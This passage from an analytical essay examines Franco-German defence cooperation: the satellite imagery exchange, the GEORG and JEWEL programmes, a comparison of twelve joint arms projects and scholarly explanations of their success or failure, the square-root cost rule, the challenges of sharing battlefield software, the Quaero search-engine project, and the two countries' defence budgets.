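An annual quota sets each country's share of the pictures but not whose request comes first on a particular day. A satellite 800 kilometres up passes over about 400 kilometres of ground each minute, so it may have only two minutes over a war zone. If France and Germany together request 40 pictures and the satellite can take only 25, the other 15 have to be dropped. Germany could therefore receive its full annual share but get most of it on quiet days.

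Requests for images are also sensitive. If Germany orders pictures of an airfield in Africa, anyone who sees the order learns that Germany is interested in it. Encryption can protect the pictures, but the satellite's controllers can usually work out where it was pointing. Public descriptions of the exchange do not cover how the two countries handle priority or hide their requests from each other, so it is hard to judge how independent each country's programming was in a crisis.

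### Paying for a French satellite

A wider European plan, MUSIS, was meant to replace the French, German and Italian systems. The countries failed to agree, and in 2010 France started a national programme under the same name (Airbus, 2025). Six countries had also been trying to create a common ground system, but that effort had apparently stalled just as the Franco-German stations neared completion. France and Germany were connecting satellites they already owned, and found it easier to agree than the six countries planning a new system.

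The French programme produced three optical satellites called CSO. Belgium, Greece, Italy and Spain had co-owned the earlier Helios satellites with France, but France decided to own CSO alone and give partners what a witness before the Assemblée nationale called "a form of drawing right", which entitles them to pictures. The French space agency controls the CSO satellites from Toulouse.

France had ordered the first two satellites for €795 million, with an option for a third if a partner helped to pay for it. In February 2015 the head of the DGA announced that Germany would contribute. Industry would build the satellite in France to French specifications, and Germany would get access to the whole system. The two governments signed the agreement in July. France would pay for a ground segment to use SARah, the successor to SAR-Lupe.

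| Systems | From France | From Germany | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | Helios 2, two optical and infrared satellites | SAR-Lupe, five radar satellites | Equivalent amounts of imagery |
| Second exchange | CSO, three optical and infrared satellites | SARah, three radar satellites | Germany pays towards the third CSO satellite; France pays for its SARah ground segment |

Germany contributed €210 million, according to Air & Cosmos' *Franco-German military satellite to launch on Ariane 6*. An official told SpaceNews in 2015 that Germany would pay slightly less than half the cost of the third satellite and receive 20 percent of the system's data. *A new German space policy?* (2016), on the specialist blog Satellite Observation, puts the German share at two-thirds. The satellite therefore cost a little over €420 million if the official was right, or about €315 million if the blog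 was. The other two satellites cost €795 million, so Germany paid between 17 and 19 percent of the total, excluding launches and ground equipment, for 20 percent of the data. On that basis the price was fair, and Germany also contributed radar images.

The timing also favoured Germany. Its access was to begin with the first CSO satellite, which France launched in December 2018. The second followed two years later, but the third, the one Germany had helped to buy, did not reach orbit until March 2025.

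Many Germans nevertheless disliked the deal because the money went to factories in France. Ursula von der Leyen, then defence minister, was criticised for it at home. *La « mue » de la politique spatiale allemande* (Winter, 2019), a French study based on about ten interviews in Germany, reports that financing a French programme without getting industrial work in return seemed incomprehensible there. The people Winter met in Bonn and Berlin wanted signs of trust and respect from the French. The sample is small, but the complaint is the familiar one about fair return, which had caused little trouble while the two countries only exchanged images.

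France depended on German industry too. Two of the three SARah satellites, launched in 2023, could not at first unfold their antennas. OHB eventually freed the antennas, but heise online's *Test of patience in orbit* reports that the manoeuvres used so much fuel that the satellites will probably have much shorter working lives. France was less exposed than before because it had also signed an agreement in 2019 for access to Italy's newer radar satellites.

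### Germany wants its own cameras

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had wanted optical satellites for years, and around 2009 the German space agency, DLR, was planning one called HiROS. According to Satellite Observation, the BND wanted to be independent of the French, but the defence ministry apparently didn't share this aim.

In 2010 SpaceNews reported that DGA officials objected, arguing that a European system would never make progress if each country insisted on developing technology already in service elsewhere. Their point about cost was reasonable, but accepting it would have left France as the permanent supplier of optical images.

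The US Embassy Berlin diplomatic cable *Ohb-System to Build German Optical Spy Satellite; Looking at U.S. Market* (2009) gives a more commercial explanation. OHB's chief executive, Berry Smutny, told an American diplomat that the German branch of Astrium, now part of Airbus, was originally going to lead HiROS. The Germans then concluded that France would use its influence in Astrium's parent company to stop the project, because HiROS would compete with French commercial satellites. They made OHB the prime contractor so that a purely German firm would be in charge, "at least on paper", though Astrium would still assemble the part carrying the cameras.

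Smutny was an interested party because he ran the company that gained from the decision. In the same conversation, he called France an "evil empire" that stole German technology. But the story fits OHB's wider record. Winter writes that the company won German reconnaissance contracts by offering low prices and purely German ownership, and that officials and industry in Germany described Airbus as "too powerful, too rich, too big". OHB had already beaten Astrium to the SAR-Lupe contract in 2001. The rivals also worked together when Airbus built one of the SARah satellites as OHB's subcontractor.

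HiROS went no further, but the idea returned after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The German government wanted to know whether Russian troops were also moving secretly in eastern Ukraine, but a private supplier delivered no images for days. It is unclear why French pictures did not meet the need. The chancellor's office decided that the BND needed its own satellites. *German intelligence agency gets spy satellite funds* (Chase, 2017) quotes a document in which the office said it was not adequate to depend on third parties, buy pictures commercially or "make requests of international partners".

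French politicians use the same argument for France's own satellites. In their 2025 *Rapport d'information*, the deputies Saint-Martin and Vignon write that France could stay out of the Iraq war in 2003 partly because its own sources showed no weapons of mass destruction there. They argue that relying on outside sources puts a country in the hands of its "partners". France could hardly deny that this reasoning also applies to Germany.

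In November 2017 OHB signed a contract worth up to €400 million for the new system, GEORG, for which Airbus had also bid. French officials seem to have said little about GEORG in public, perhaps because the German defence ministry had already committed to CSO. French concern about OHB itself is easier to document. When Airbus, Thales and Leonardo discussed merging their space businesses, Saint-Martin and Vignon warned that competition rules might force the three companies to sell assets to OHB, which would make it a serious competitor.

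GEORG has been a poor bargain so far. OHB was to launch the first satellite in 2022, but by February 2026 the launch had been delayed until some time that year. The government had reportedly spent more than €500 million on it, well over twice its contribution to CSO. The BND was still using images from the Bundeswehr, commercial companies and foreign services, especially American ones.

### Whether the sharing survived

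The exchange outlasted the German decision to buy optical satellites. In May 2025, more than seven years after OHB signed the GEORG contract, Saint-Martin and Vignon still described France as receiving German radar data in return for CSO images. By then the two countries had replaced both systems named at Schwerin. According to Evertiq, OHB had also won a contract to build the French ground segment for SARah, with two five-year options to operate it. The contract suggests that the exchange was expected to continue.

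The exchange has a good record compared with the joint fighter and tank programmes, but GEORG has not yet fully tested it. Until at least early 2026, Germany had optical satellites on order but none in use, so it still needed French images. GEORG also belongs to the BND, while the exchange serves the armed forces. The Bundeswehr could lose interest in CSO only if the BND shared its images generously or the military bought optical satellites of its own.

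Three groups of companies are now offering something close to that. In May 2026 OHB and Helsing formed a consortium with Hensoldt and Norway's Kongsberg for a satellite reconnaissance system linked to targeting software. Airbus announced a rival project, as did Rheinmetall in partnership with the Finnish company Iceye. Airbus (2026) promises to combine optical, infrared and radar data, so a German customer could buy the whole range at home. The remaining reasons for the data exchange would then be smaller advantages, such as more frequent passes and a reserve if one country's satellites failed.

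Germany is also getting more radar imagery. In December 2025 Rheinmetall and Iceye won a contract worth about €1.7 billion to supply radar images until the end of 2030, mainly to protect the German brigade in Lithuania. European Security & Defence (2025) reports that the companies will operate the satellites and use AI to evaluate the images. This could give Germany more images to offer France, if its contract allows it to share them.

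France therefore has more reason to worry about losing the exchange than it did in 2002. It still has no radar satellites, although it can turn to Italy or buy images commercially. The exchange gave both armies images that they would otherwise have had to pay much more for or request from the United States. But it did not persuade Germany to keep relying on France, and the 2015 payment may have strengthened the case for a German alternative.

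### JEWEL and the July clauses

On 15 October 2025 the two defence ministers signed a letter of intent for JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout). Early warning means detecting a missile launch and tracking the missile so that air defences have a chance to intercept it. Europe relies heavily on the United States for this, and the French ministry describes JEWEL as a complement to American warning.

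France and Germany would each launch one or two satellites into geostationary orbit, according to Forecast International's *JEWEL and Odin’s Eye Signal Europe’s Push for Space-Based Strategic Independence*. In this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a satellite stays above the same part of the Earth and can watch for the heat of a rocket engine. Two satellites far enough apart can locate the heat source because their lines of sight cross, whereas one satellite measures only its direction. Each country could therefore detect a launch alone, but would track the missile better with the other's data. This advantage would remain even if both countries owned the same equipment, unlike the benefit of exchanging optical and radar images.

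JEWEL also allows much less time for negotiation. A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 kilometres away arrives in roughly a quarter of an hour, so the two countries have to exchange data automatically. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) predicts that interfaces, budgets, workshare and governance, rather than hardware, will hold JEWEL back. Money is already an issue. Germany has announced €35 billion for military space over five years, while France still had no 2026 budget when Macron had to promise extra funds for JEWEL that January. The two countries aim to have the system in service by 2030.

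The Franco-German Defence and Security Council agreed at Nörvenich in July 2026 to continue JEWEL in space, on the ground and in command and control, and to bring in more partners gradually. It also promised to "continue and intensify" work on the next generation of reconnaissance satellites, five weeks after the two governments gave up the joint fighter. According to a SatNews headline, France has since chosen Thales Alenia Space to build its next military optical constellation, so a German contribution could again pay for work in France.

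The two governments also promised to use Ariane 6, the European rocket, more often for military satellites, which addressed an old French grievance. In 2013 Germany had chosen the American Falcon 9 for two of the SARah satellites, and in early 2026 GEORG also seemed likely to launch with SpaceX.

The July undertaking on communications satellites is more tentative. The governments promised only to explore connecting IRIS², the planned EU network of about 300 satellites, with Germany's separate constellation. Grosswald's *Signal No. 23 · Satellite duplication, factory conversion* (2026) points out that Airbus earns money from both projects, while taxpayers pay for any duplication.

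IRIS² and the German constellation are a closer parallel to Arcadia and a German platform than the exchange of images is, because the two systems in each pair would do much the same job. Neither country could therefore offer the other a capability it lacks. The main benefit would be a backup. If an enemy jammed the German satellites, a German brigade in Lithuania could switch to IRIS², provided its terminals worked with both networks and someone had kept capacity free. France alone could not promise that capacity, because the European Commission runs the IRIS² programme.

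## What the programmes have in common and how software differs

The table below lists twelve Franco-German arms programmes in order of starting date, counting the three Euromissile weapons as one. Five gave both countries what they had agreed to build or share. Six broke up, if MGCS is included. The two armies no longer plan to use the same tank. The Eurodrone doesn't fit either group yet.

| Programme | Leader | Shares (France / Germany) | Requirements | Alternatives (France / Germany) | Point of rupture | Result |
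|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tank, 1957 | None | Never fixed | Nearly alike | Own prototype / own prototype | Trials of 1963 | AMX-30 and Leopard 1 |
| Transall, 1959 | Joint consortium | About 30 / 70 | One specification | American transport / the same | None | 214 built |
| Euromissile weapons, early 1960s | Joint company | Roughly equal | Alike for MILAN, different for Roland | Older national missiles / the same | None | All three delivered |
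| Alpha Jet, 1969 | Dassault | Roughly equal | Trainer / attack aircraft, same airframe | National trainer / American aircraft | None | 480 built |
| Battle tank, 1980 | Unsettled | Never fixed | New tank by 1990 / no hurry | Develop alone / Leopard 2 | 1982, before development | Leclerc; Germany kept the Leopard 2 |
| Fighter, 1983 | Contested | About 25 / 25, with three other countries | Light, for carriers / heavier, for air combat | Dassault's ACX / Eurofighter with the other three | August 1985, before development | Rafale and Eurofighter |
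| Tiger, 1984 | German procurement agency | Roughly equal | Separate versions | American Apache / the same | None before delivery; Germany skipped the 2022 upgrade | Both armies equipped, very late |
| Satellite image exchange, 2002 | None | Each pays for its own | Complementary | Italian radar images / American images | None | Working since about 2010 |
| FCAS fighter, 2017 | Dassault | Half each, then a third each with Spain | Carriers and French nuclear weapons / neither | New Rafale / F-35 or other partners | June 2026, before a flyable aircraft | Abandoned; combat cloud continues |
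| MGCS tank, 2017 | Germany | Half each | Lighter, by 2037 / heavier, no deadline | CAPINT / Leopard 3 | 2026, before the choice of gun | Joint research, separate tanks |
| Patrol aircraft (MAWS), 2018 | No prime contractor chosen | Never fixed | Needed by 2035 / by 2025 | Modernised Atlantique / Boeing P-8 | 2021, before development | Germany bought the P-8 |
| Eurodrone, contract of 2022 | Airbus in Germany | 20 / 35 percent of planned orders | One engine / two engines | Cheaper French drones / American or Israeli drones | 2026, during development | Continues without French purchases |

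### A rival product at home

The table only weakly supports the common claim that joint programmes succeed when the partners want the same thing. The two armies wanted nearly the same tank in 1957 and still built two, while the Tiger reached both armies although they wanted different helicopters. Neither clear leadership nor equal shares distinguishes the programmes that succeeded from those that did not. Dassault led both the Alpha Jet and the FCAS fighter, and MGCS had equal shares while the Transall did not.

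The broken programmes are better distinguished from the successful ones by whether a partner had a domestic alternative. In five of the six broken programmes, at least one partner's own industry had a tank or fighter, in production or as a prototype, that could do much the same job. The exception is the patrol aircraft, where Germany's alternative came from Boeing. None of the five successful programmes faced a new domestic rival when it began. Both countries could have bought American transports or helicopters instead, and in 1986 Germany nearly did, but American products don't have French or German factory managers and workers lobbying for them.

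All six also broke down before the partners had signed a contract for the full development of a common design. The Tiger, whose governments had already signed one, survived the end of the Cold War. This may partly be because governments sign such contracts only for programmes they already believe in, so the signature may reflect their commitment more than it creates it.

The evidence for these patterns is thin. There are only twelve programmes, while requirements, leadership, shares and domestic rivals can combine in 16 ways even if each is judged only as present or absent. The causes also occur together. In 1985 France had its own prototype, a different requirement, a demanding manufacturer and a small carrier, and nobody can rerun the negotiations with one of them removed. A domestic rival is also easier to notice after a programme has failed.

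The period also matters, because every weapon that the two countries developed together and both received dates from before 1990, when German industry was still catching up. The growth of that industry could explain both the domestic rivals and the failures. Finally, these are famous programmes, and programmes often become famous by going wrong. Britain alone took part in 64 cooperative equipment programmes in 1998–99, according to the National Audit Office's *Maximising the Benefits of Defence Equipment Co-operation* (2001), and few of them were well known outside the defence ministry. A full list of Franco-German work on ammunition, radios and engine parts might show a better record.

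*Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration* (Lorell and Lowell, 1995), a broader study, points in a similar direction. It draws on 20 years of aircraft research at RAND, an American institute, and lists nine features of the better joint programmes, including similar requirements, similar replacement dates, companies that actively want to work together, no duplicated tasks and a single chain of command. The point about replacement dates fits the table well, since they were far apart for the 1980 tank, MGCS and the patrol aircraft. The point about a single chain of command fits less well, because the Transall was built by a consortium on three assembly lines and still flew for more than fifty years.

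### What scholars have proposed

*The European armaments industry at the crossroads*, an article from about 1990 by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, focuses on national companies. A weapon stays in service for decades, so a company that loses one large contract may not survive until the next. Governments therefore try to give each national champion a steady flow of work. Moravcsik concluded from interviews and case studies that France left the fighter programme in 1985 and Germany left the tank programme in 1982 because of pressure to protect national industry and its freedom to export. He thought military and geopolitical disagreements might have mattered more in the 1950s and 1960s.

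Émile Blanc, who headed the DGA in 1985, asked the defence minister for permission to withdraw from the fighter project. The next year he took over Snecma, whose engine would power the French alternative. His move shows how close the agency was to the companies it supervised, but it doesn't prove that he had acted for Snecma, since French officials commonly moved between the two.

FCAS and MGCS are a fairer test of Moravcsik's explanation because they began more than 25 years after Moravcsik wrote, and both fit it. Dassault and Airbus fought over who would still be able to build a fighter, and Rheinmetall and Nexter over who would still make large tank guns. Defence specialists told Tran in October 2026 that diverging industrial and commercial interests had undermined the tank programme. The explanation fits less well for the patrol aircraft, where Germany bought from Boeing, and for the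 Eurodrone, where the French government dropped its purchases although Dassault stood to lose work. In those two cases the armed forces wanted something sooner or something different, and their governments gave that priority.

In his book on the Tiger, Ulrich Krotz argues instead that decades of regular meetings, symbolic gestures and exchanges gave French and German officials a shared sense that their countries belong together, and that this shaped what each government thought it wanted. This helps explain why they chose the Tiger in 1987, when buying Apaches would probably have been cheaper, why Helmut Kohl wanted France in the fighter programme, and why the MGCS tank programme lasted nine years on €25 million.

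But the two governments had these ties during all twelve programmes, so the ties cannot explain why some delivered and others failed. They better explain why France and Germany keep starting programmes together and take so long to admit that one has failed. Moravcsik also recognises these diplomatic motives, from the reconciliation of the 1950s to the plans of Helmut Schmidt and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in the 1970s, but he thinks security-related concerns are rarely decisive.

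*When Collaboration Works* (DeVore and Stai, 2019) and other studies have returned to realism, which explains what states do mainly by their security and power. A simple version, in which a common enemy pushes allies together, explains this case poorly. France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter in the fifth year of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, and the danger seems to have made both more eager for equipment they could get soon. A version that stresses each state's wish to arm itself independently fits France very well, but it fits Germany less well because Germany has been willing to depend on American aircraft.

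The economist Keith Hartley explains in the Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* that each partner in an aircraft programme demands a share of the advanced work on the airframe, engine and electronics, plus its own flight test centre and final assembly line. This raises the total cost, although each country may still pay less than it would alone. In *The Economics of Smart Defense*, Hartley also blames duplicated management and the self-interest of ministries, armed forces, companies and politicians.

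The partners' wish to learn makes this worse. In the Tornado, a fighter built by Britain, Germany and Italy, the German government insisted that German companies develop the section with the moving wings. Lorell and Lowell report that it did so because the Germans had less experience than the British. The "best athlete" principle in FCAS was an attempt to stop partners from claiming work in order to gain experience.

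Hartley's account explains why joint programmes are expensive better than it explains why they collapse. The Eurofighter partners argued at length over workshare and used four assembly lines, but they delivered more than 600 aircraft. The Franco-German programmes that delivered aircraft were expensive too. According to Lorell and Lowell, French costs between 1965 and 1970 overran by 37 percent on both the Transall and the Alpha Jet, while purely French aircraft programmes ranged from 3 percent under budget to 33 percent over. The Jaguar, which France built with Britain, had the largest overrun, at 309 percent. The Alpha Jet figure is weak evidence because that programme had barely begun by 1970.

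Moravcsik and Hartley are easiest to reconcile if workshare matters most when a company has an alternative to the joint programme. Dassault refused an equal role in 1985 because it could build the Rafale instead, while Dornier accepted a junior role in the Alpha Jet because it would otherwise have had less work.

### The square root of the number of partners

Officials have a rule of thumb that the cost of a weapon rises with the square root of the number of countries that develop it, and the length of the programme with the cube root of that number. Moravcsik traces the rule to a May 1976 article in the *Revue de Défense Nationale* by Jean-Laurens Delpech, who then ran the French procurement agency.

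Moravcsik states the rule for unit cost, as do Lorell and Lowell. Later users have often applied it to development cost, which makes more sense. If every aircraft cost 41 percent more as soon as a second country joined, no government would have a financial reason to cooperate.

Under the rule for development, if one country would pay C to develop a weapon alone, n equal partners pay C × √n between them, or C ÷ √n each. Two partners together pay 1.41 times the national cost, or 0.71 times each. Three pay 1.73 times, or 0.58 each, and four pay twice as much, or half each. If a tank would cost either country €6 billion to develop alone, France and Germany would together spend about €8.5 billion on a joint one. Each would save €1.8 billion, but a programme that would have taken ten years would take twelve and a half.

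The best figures for testing the rule come from the National Audit Office, which found five programmes for which British officials had estimated the cost of both joint and national development. The table sets each national estimate at 100.

| Programme | Partners | Joint estimate | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
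| Tornado fighter | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The estimates fit the rule closely, perhaps too closely. They date from the time of approval and are not final costs, and the auditors warned that nobody can establish how reliable an estimate was for an option the government rejected. Officials may also have had the rule in mind. Lorell and Lowell mention that the inspector general of the US defence department used it in 1992 to calculate possible savings. There is no sign that the British did the same, but Tornado fits worst of the five programmes, and its development began before Delpech's article. None of the five was purely Franco-German.

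Other researchers doubt the square-root rule. Lorell and Lowell say it has no basis in empirical analysis. Moravcsik agrees, and cites data on fighters in which European joint programmes were slightly more efficient on average than those of single European countries, measured by cost divided by a performance score. The joint programmes also took only slightly longer, but he counted from the start of development, which leaves out the years governments spent agreeing on a requirement. In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (2014), Hartley and Braddon found no simple linear relationship between the number of partners and inefficiency, and thought that two countries could work together efficiently, though they had trouble with the data. Their finding doesn't refute the rule, because a square-root relationship isn't linear.

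Overruns are measured against a programme's own budget, so they do not show whether a joint programme costs more than a national one. A joint programme can cost 41 percent more and still finish on budget if the budget allowed for it. A 1999 McKinsey review, cited in the Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation*, found that cost overruns and delays were each 30 percent greater in transnational projects than in comparable national ones. The National Audit Office, which asked the managers of British programmes, attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion overrun to cooperation. (Its text gives this as 2 percent, although £145 million is 11 percent of that sum.) Of the £145 million, £100 million came from redefining the Eurofighter to meet German worries about cost.

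The rule is therefore only a rough guide to what two or three governments should budget for development. It also assumes that the partners pay equally. If one pays more than 71 percent of a two-country programme, the rule predicts that it would have spent less by developing alone. West Germany ordered 69 percent of the first Transalls, so by this rule it saved almost nothing on development, though its industry gained the experience it wanted.

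### Software has no production line

Fighters are expensive both to develop and to build. Moravcsik cites a French parliamentary report which implies that production and other variable costs make up 60 to 70 percent of the total for a fighter from a single European country. Much of the benefit of a joint programme comes from lowering these costs, because workers get faster as they build more aircraft. By contrast, once programmers have finished a data-integration platform, another copy costs almost nothing, though the army still has to pay for servers, installation and training.

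Software has no assembly lines to duplicate, and a government that cuts its order doesn't take work away from a factory that is already tooled up. This removes one familiar quarrel, but it also leaves much less work to divide under fair return. In an aircraft programme, a country can accept foreign leadership of the design in exchange for building wings for thirty years. In a software programme, nearly all the paid work is design, integration and maintenance. The partners would be dividing the same work that governments fought over in the fighter programme, without the production work that used to make a compromise easier.

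Frequent updates also require partners to make more joint decisions. Germany had to decide once, about thirty years after the main Tiger contract, whether to pay for an upgrade. A platform updated every 90 days, as the American army's Maven was, would go through about 130 versions in the same period, and each time someone would have to choose which army's requests came first. A committee that takes three months to decide would always be one version behind. Dassault's argument for a single architect is therefore at least as strong for software as for aircraft.

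On the other hand, each of these decisions matters less. If a new version is bad, the army can return to the old one the same day, whereas no one can shorten the wings of 140 finished fighters by a metre. A partner that loses one argument can also win another within a few months. This could make France and Germany more willing to let each other decide, provided that the contract gives each side a fair number of wins.

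Joint programmes were also designed for slower work. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde expect the newer, product-driven companies to coexist with established ones, which are still better at the architecture of large systems, certification and long-term support. A platform needs both kinds of skill, but a contract that fixes every company's share for ten years would suit only the established firms.

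Replaceable modules should help with that. Moravcsik noted that competition becomes more economical when engineers can break a complicated system into specialised parts, although fair return limits how far governments can use such competition. A tank has a single main gun, but a software platform can use a French program for drone video this year and a German one next year, or run both and compare the results. A company that loses one round can try again, so it has less reason to wreck the programme.

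Dividing the software into modules makes most of the workshare easier to settle but concentrates the dispute on the data model, which every module has to use. France and Germany could agree on everything else and still fail to agree on who controls it.

Training data is difficult for countries to share, a problem that tanks and aircraft don't have. Suppose France has 50,000 labelled pictures of Russian vehicles, many from its own satellites, and Germany has 20,000 radar images collected in Lithuania. A program trained on both sets would recognise more vehicles than one trained on either alone. But the pictures reveal how good each country's sensors are and where it was looking, and some may have come from an ally who forbade passing them on. Thomas Daum's refusal to give company staff access to the German national database also applies to this material.

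Federated learning can get around part of the problem. Each country trains a copy of the program on its own servers and sends the other only the resulting changes to the program's settings. Those changes can still reveal something about the images, so security officials would have to approve them. The governments would also need to agree on what each contribution is worth. If Germany supplied two-sevenths of the labelled images in this example, fair return might give it a two-sevenths share, but images of a rare air defence system could be worth more than thousands of images of trucks.

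Hartley compares pooled NATO equipment to a golf club, whose members could not afford their own course. Club members can go to court to enforce the rules, but governments that share a military asset have no international equivalent. They have to ask who owns the asset, who pays for it and whether a partner will really provide it in a war that the partner would prefer to avoid. A mesh in which each army holds its own copy of the data reduces this risk more than shared tanker aircraft could. But a country could still stop sending fresh data, and the existing copies would soon be out of date.

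### Quaero and Theseus

France and Germany have already tried once to compete jointly with American software companies, through Quaero, a project to build new search technology that President Jacques Chirac announced with Germany in 2005. In a later New Year's address, Chirac said that Europe had to take up the challenge of "American giants like Google and Yahoo".

Germany's part in the project was small from the start. DW reported that the only German link at the time of the speech was an agreement between a German search engine, MetaGer, and Exalead, the French company leading the project. Siemens and Bertelsmann were considering whether to join. *Europeans weigh plan on Google challenge* (O'Brien, 2006) reported in January 2006 that the governments and companies were negotiating over €1 billion to €2 billion for five years. By the end of the year, the press put the cost at €400 million.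 The larger sum had only been under discussion, and it included money from companies.

In December 2006 Hartmut Schauerte, a state secretary in the German economics ministry, announced that Germany would leave the consortium and concentrate on a national programme, Theseus. IT World Canada attributed the split to strategic and cultural differences. The Mail & Guardian quoted a ministry spokesman as saying, "The French wanted a search engine. We wanted something else." Theseus was to focus more on analysing text, while the French continued with software that could also search photographs and video.

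Both sides presented the separation as a sensible division of labour. The French agency in charge told AFP (2006) that the two programmes would complement each other and that some German companies would stay in Quaero. DW's *Taking on Google* (2006) reported that the German ministry still expected cooperation through working groups.

Professor Hendrik Speck, whom DW quoted, likewise saw a division of labour. Germany put about €120 million of public money into Theseus, and DW's *Competition for Google?* reports that a further €90 million was to come from outside the government. The first state aid went to large companies such as SAP and Siemens. Neither programme produced a rival to Google.

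Quaero counts against the idea that software is easier to share because it is cheap to copy and easy to divide. Those qualities also made Quaero easy to leave. Germany had no factory to close and no order to cancel, and it could take its companies' work home. The partnership lasted less than two years and, like those on the patrol aircraft and the 1980 tank, broke up before the partners had committed much money.

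Quaero is only a partial parallel to Arcadia. It was a research programme for a civilian market, and a German user lost nothing if a French neighbour used a different search engine. Brigades that fight side by side need to exchange data, so the armies have a reason to keep talking that Quaero's engineers lacked, although two connected platforms could meet that need.

### Two defence budgets

When France left the fighter project in 1985, it was the partner that could afford to proceed alone. Germany can now afford to do the same. Under the budget plan of summer 2025, Germany's regular defence spending was to rise from about €62 billion in 2025 to about €153 billion in 2029. A separate €100 billion fund, created in 2022, adds to spending in the earlier years. Germany has also exempted defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing.

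The French planning law allows an average of €62 billion a year from 2024 to 2030. French spending is rising too, so it should be above that average by 2029, when the German budget would be roughly twice as large. France also has to pay for its nuclear weapons from its budget. The ratio is approximate because the two countries count some costs, such as pensions, differently.

Under the square-root rule, a richer partner gains less from cooperation if it pays more. If Germany pays two-thirds of a joint development and France one-third, Germany pays 94 percent of what a national programme would cost it, and France 47 percent. Germany saves 6 percent and has to share every decision, while France saves more than half. A German minister would want something besides money in return, most obviously leadership.

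Cédric Perrin, the French senator who spoke of "competing ambitions", told Noll that Germany was increasingly following its national interests and using its special fund to expand its own arms industry. Noll found wider concern in Paris about German industrial dominance. Boris Pistorius said that both governments would have liked to continue the joint fighter, which is the closest Berlin has come to a reply, though he was not responding to Perrin.

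Perrin is right about the effect. More money lets Germany pay for its own products, and most of the broken programmes had domestic products in common. Germany can do this without any hostility towards France. German officials can point out that France protected Dassault in the same way for forty years, and that Germany accepted equal ownership of KNDS and chose French software for its domestic intelligence agency. Those two German choices are hard to reconcile with a plan to dominate, though Germany could still want to avoid French leadership.

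The financial argument for sharing is weaker still for battlefield software. If a platform cost €3 billion to develop and run for ten years, two equal partners would each save about €90 million a year under the square-root rule, or about 0.1% of Germany's planned regular defence budget for 2026. On a fighter that cost €40 billion to develop, each would save almost €12 billion in total. Germany can afford to duplicate Arcadia, but finding enough engineers to do so by 2028 is harder.
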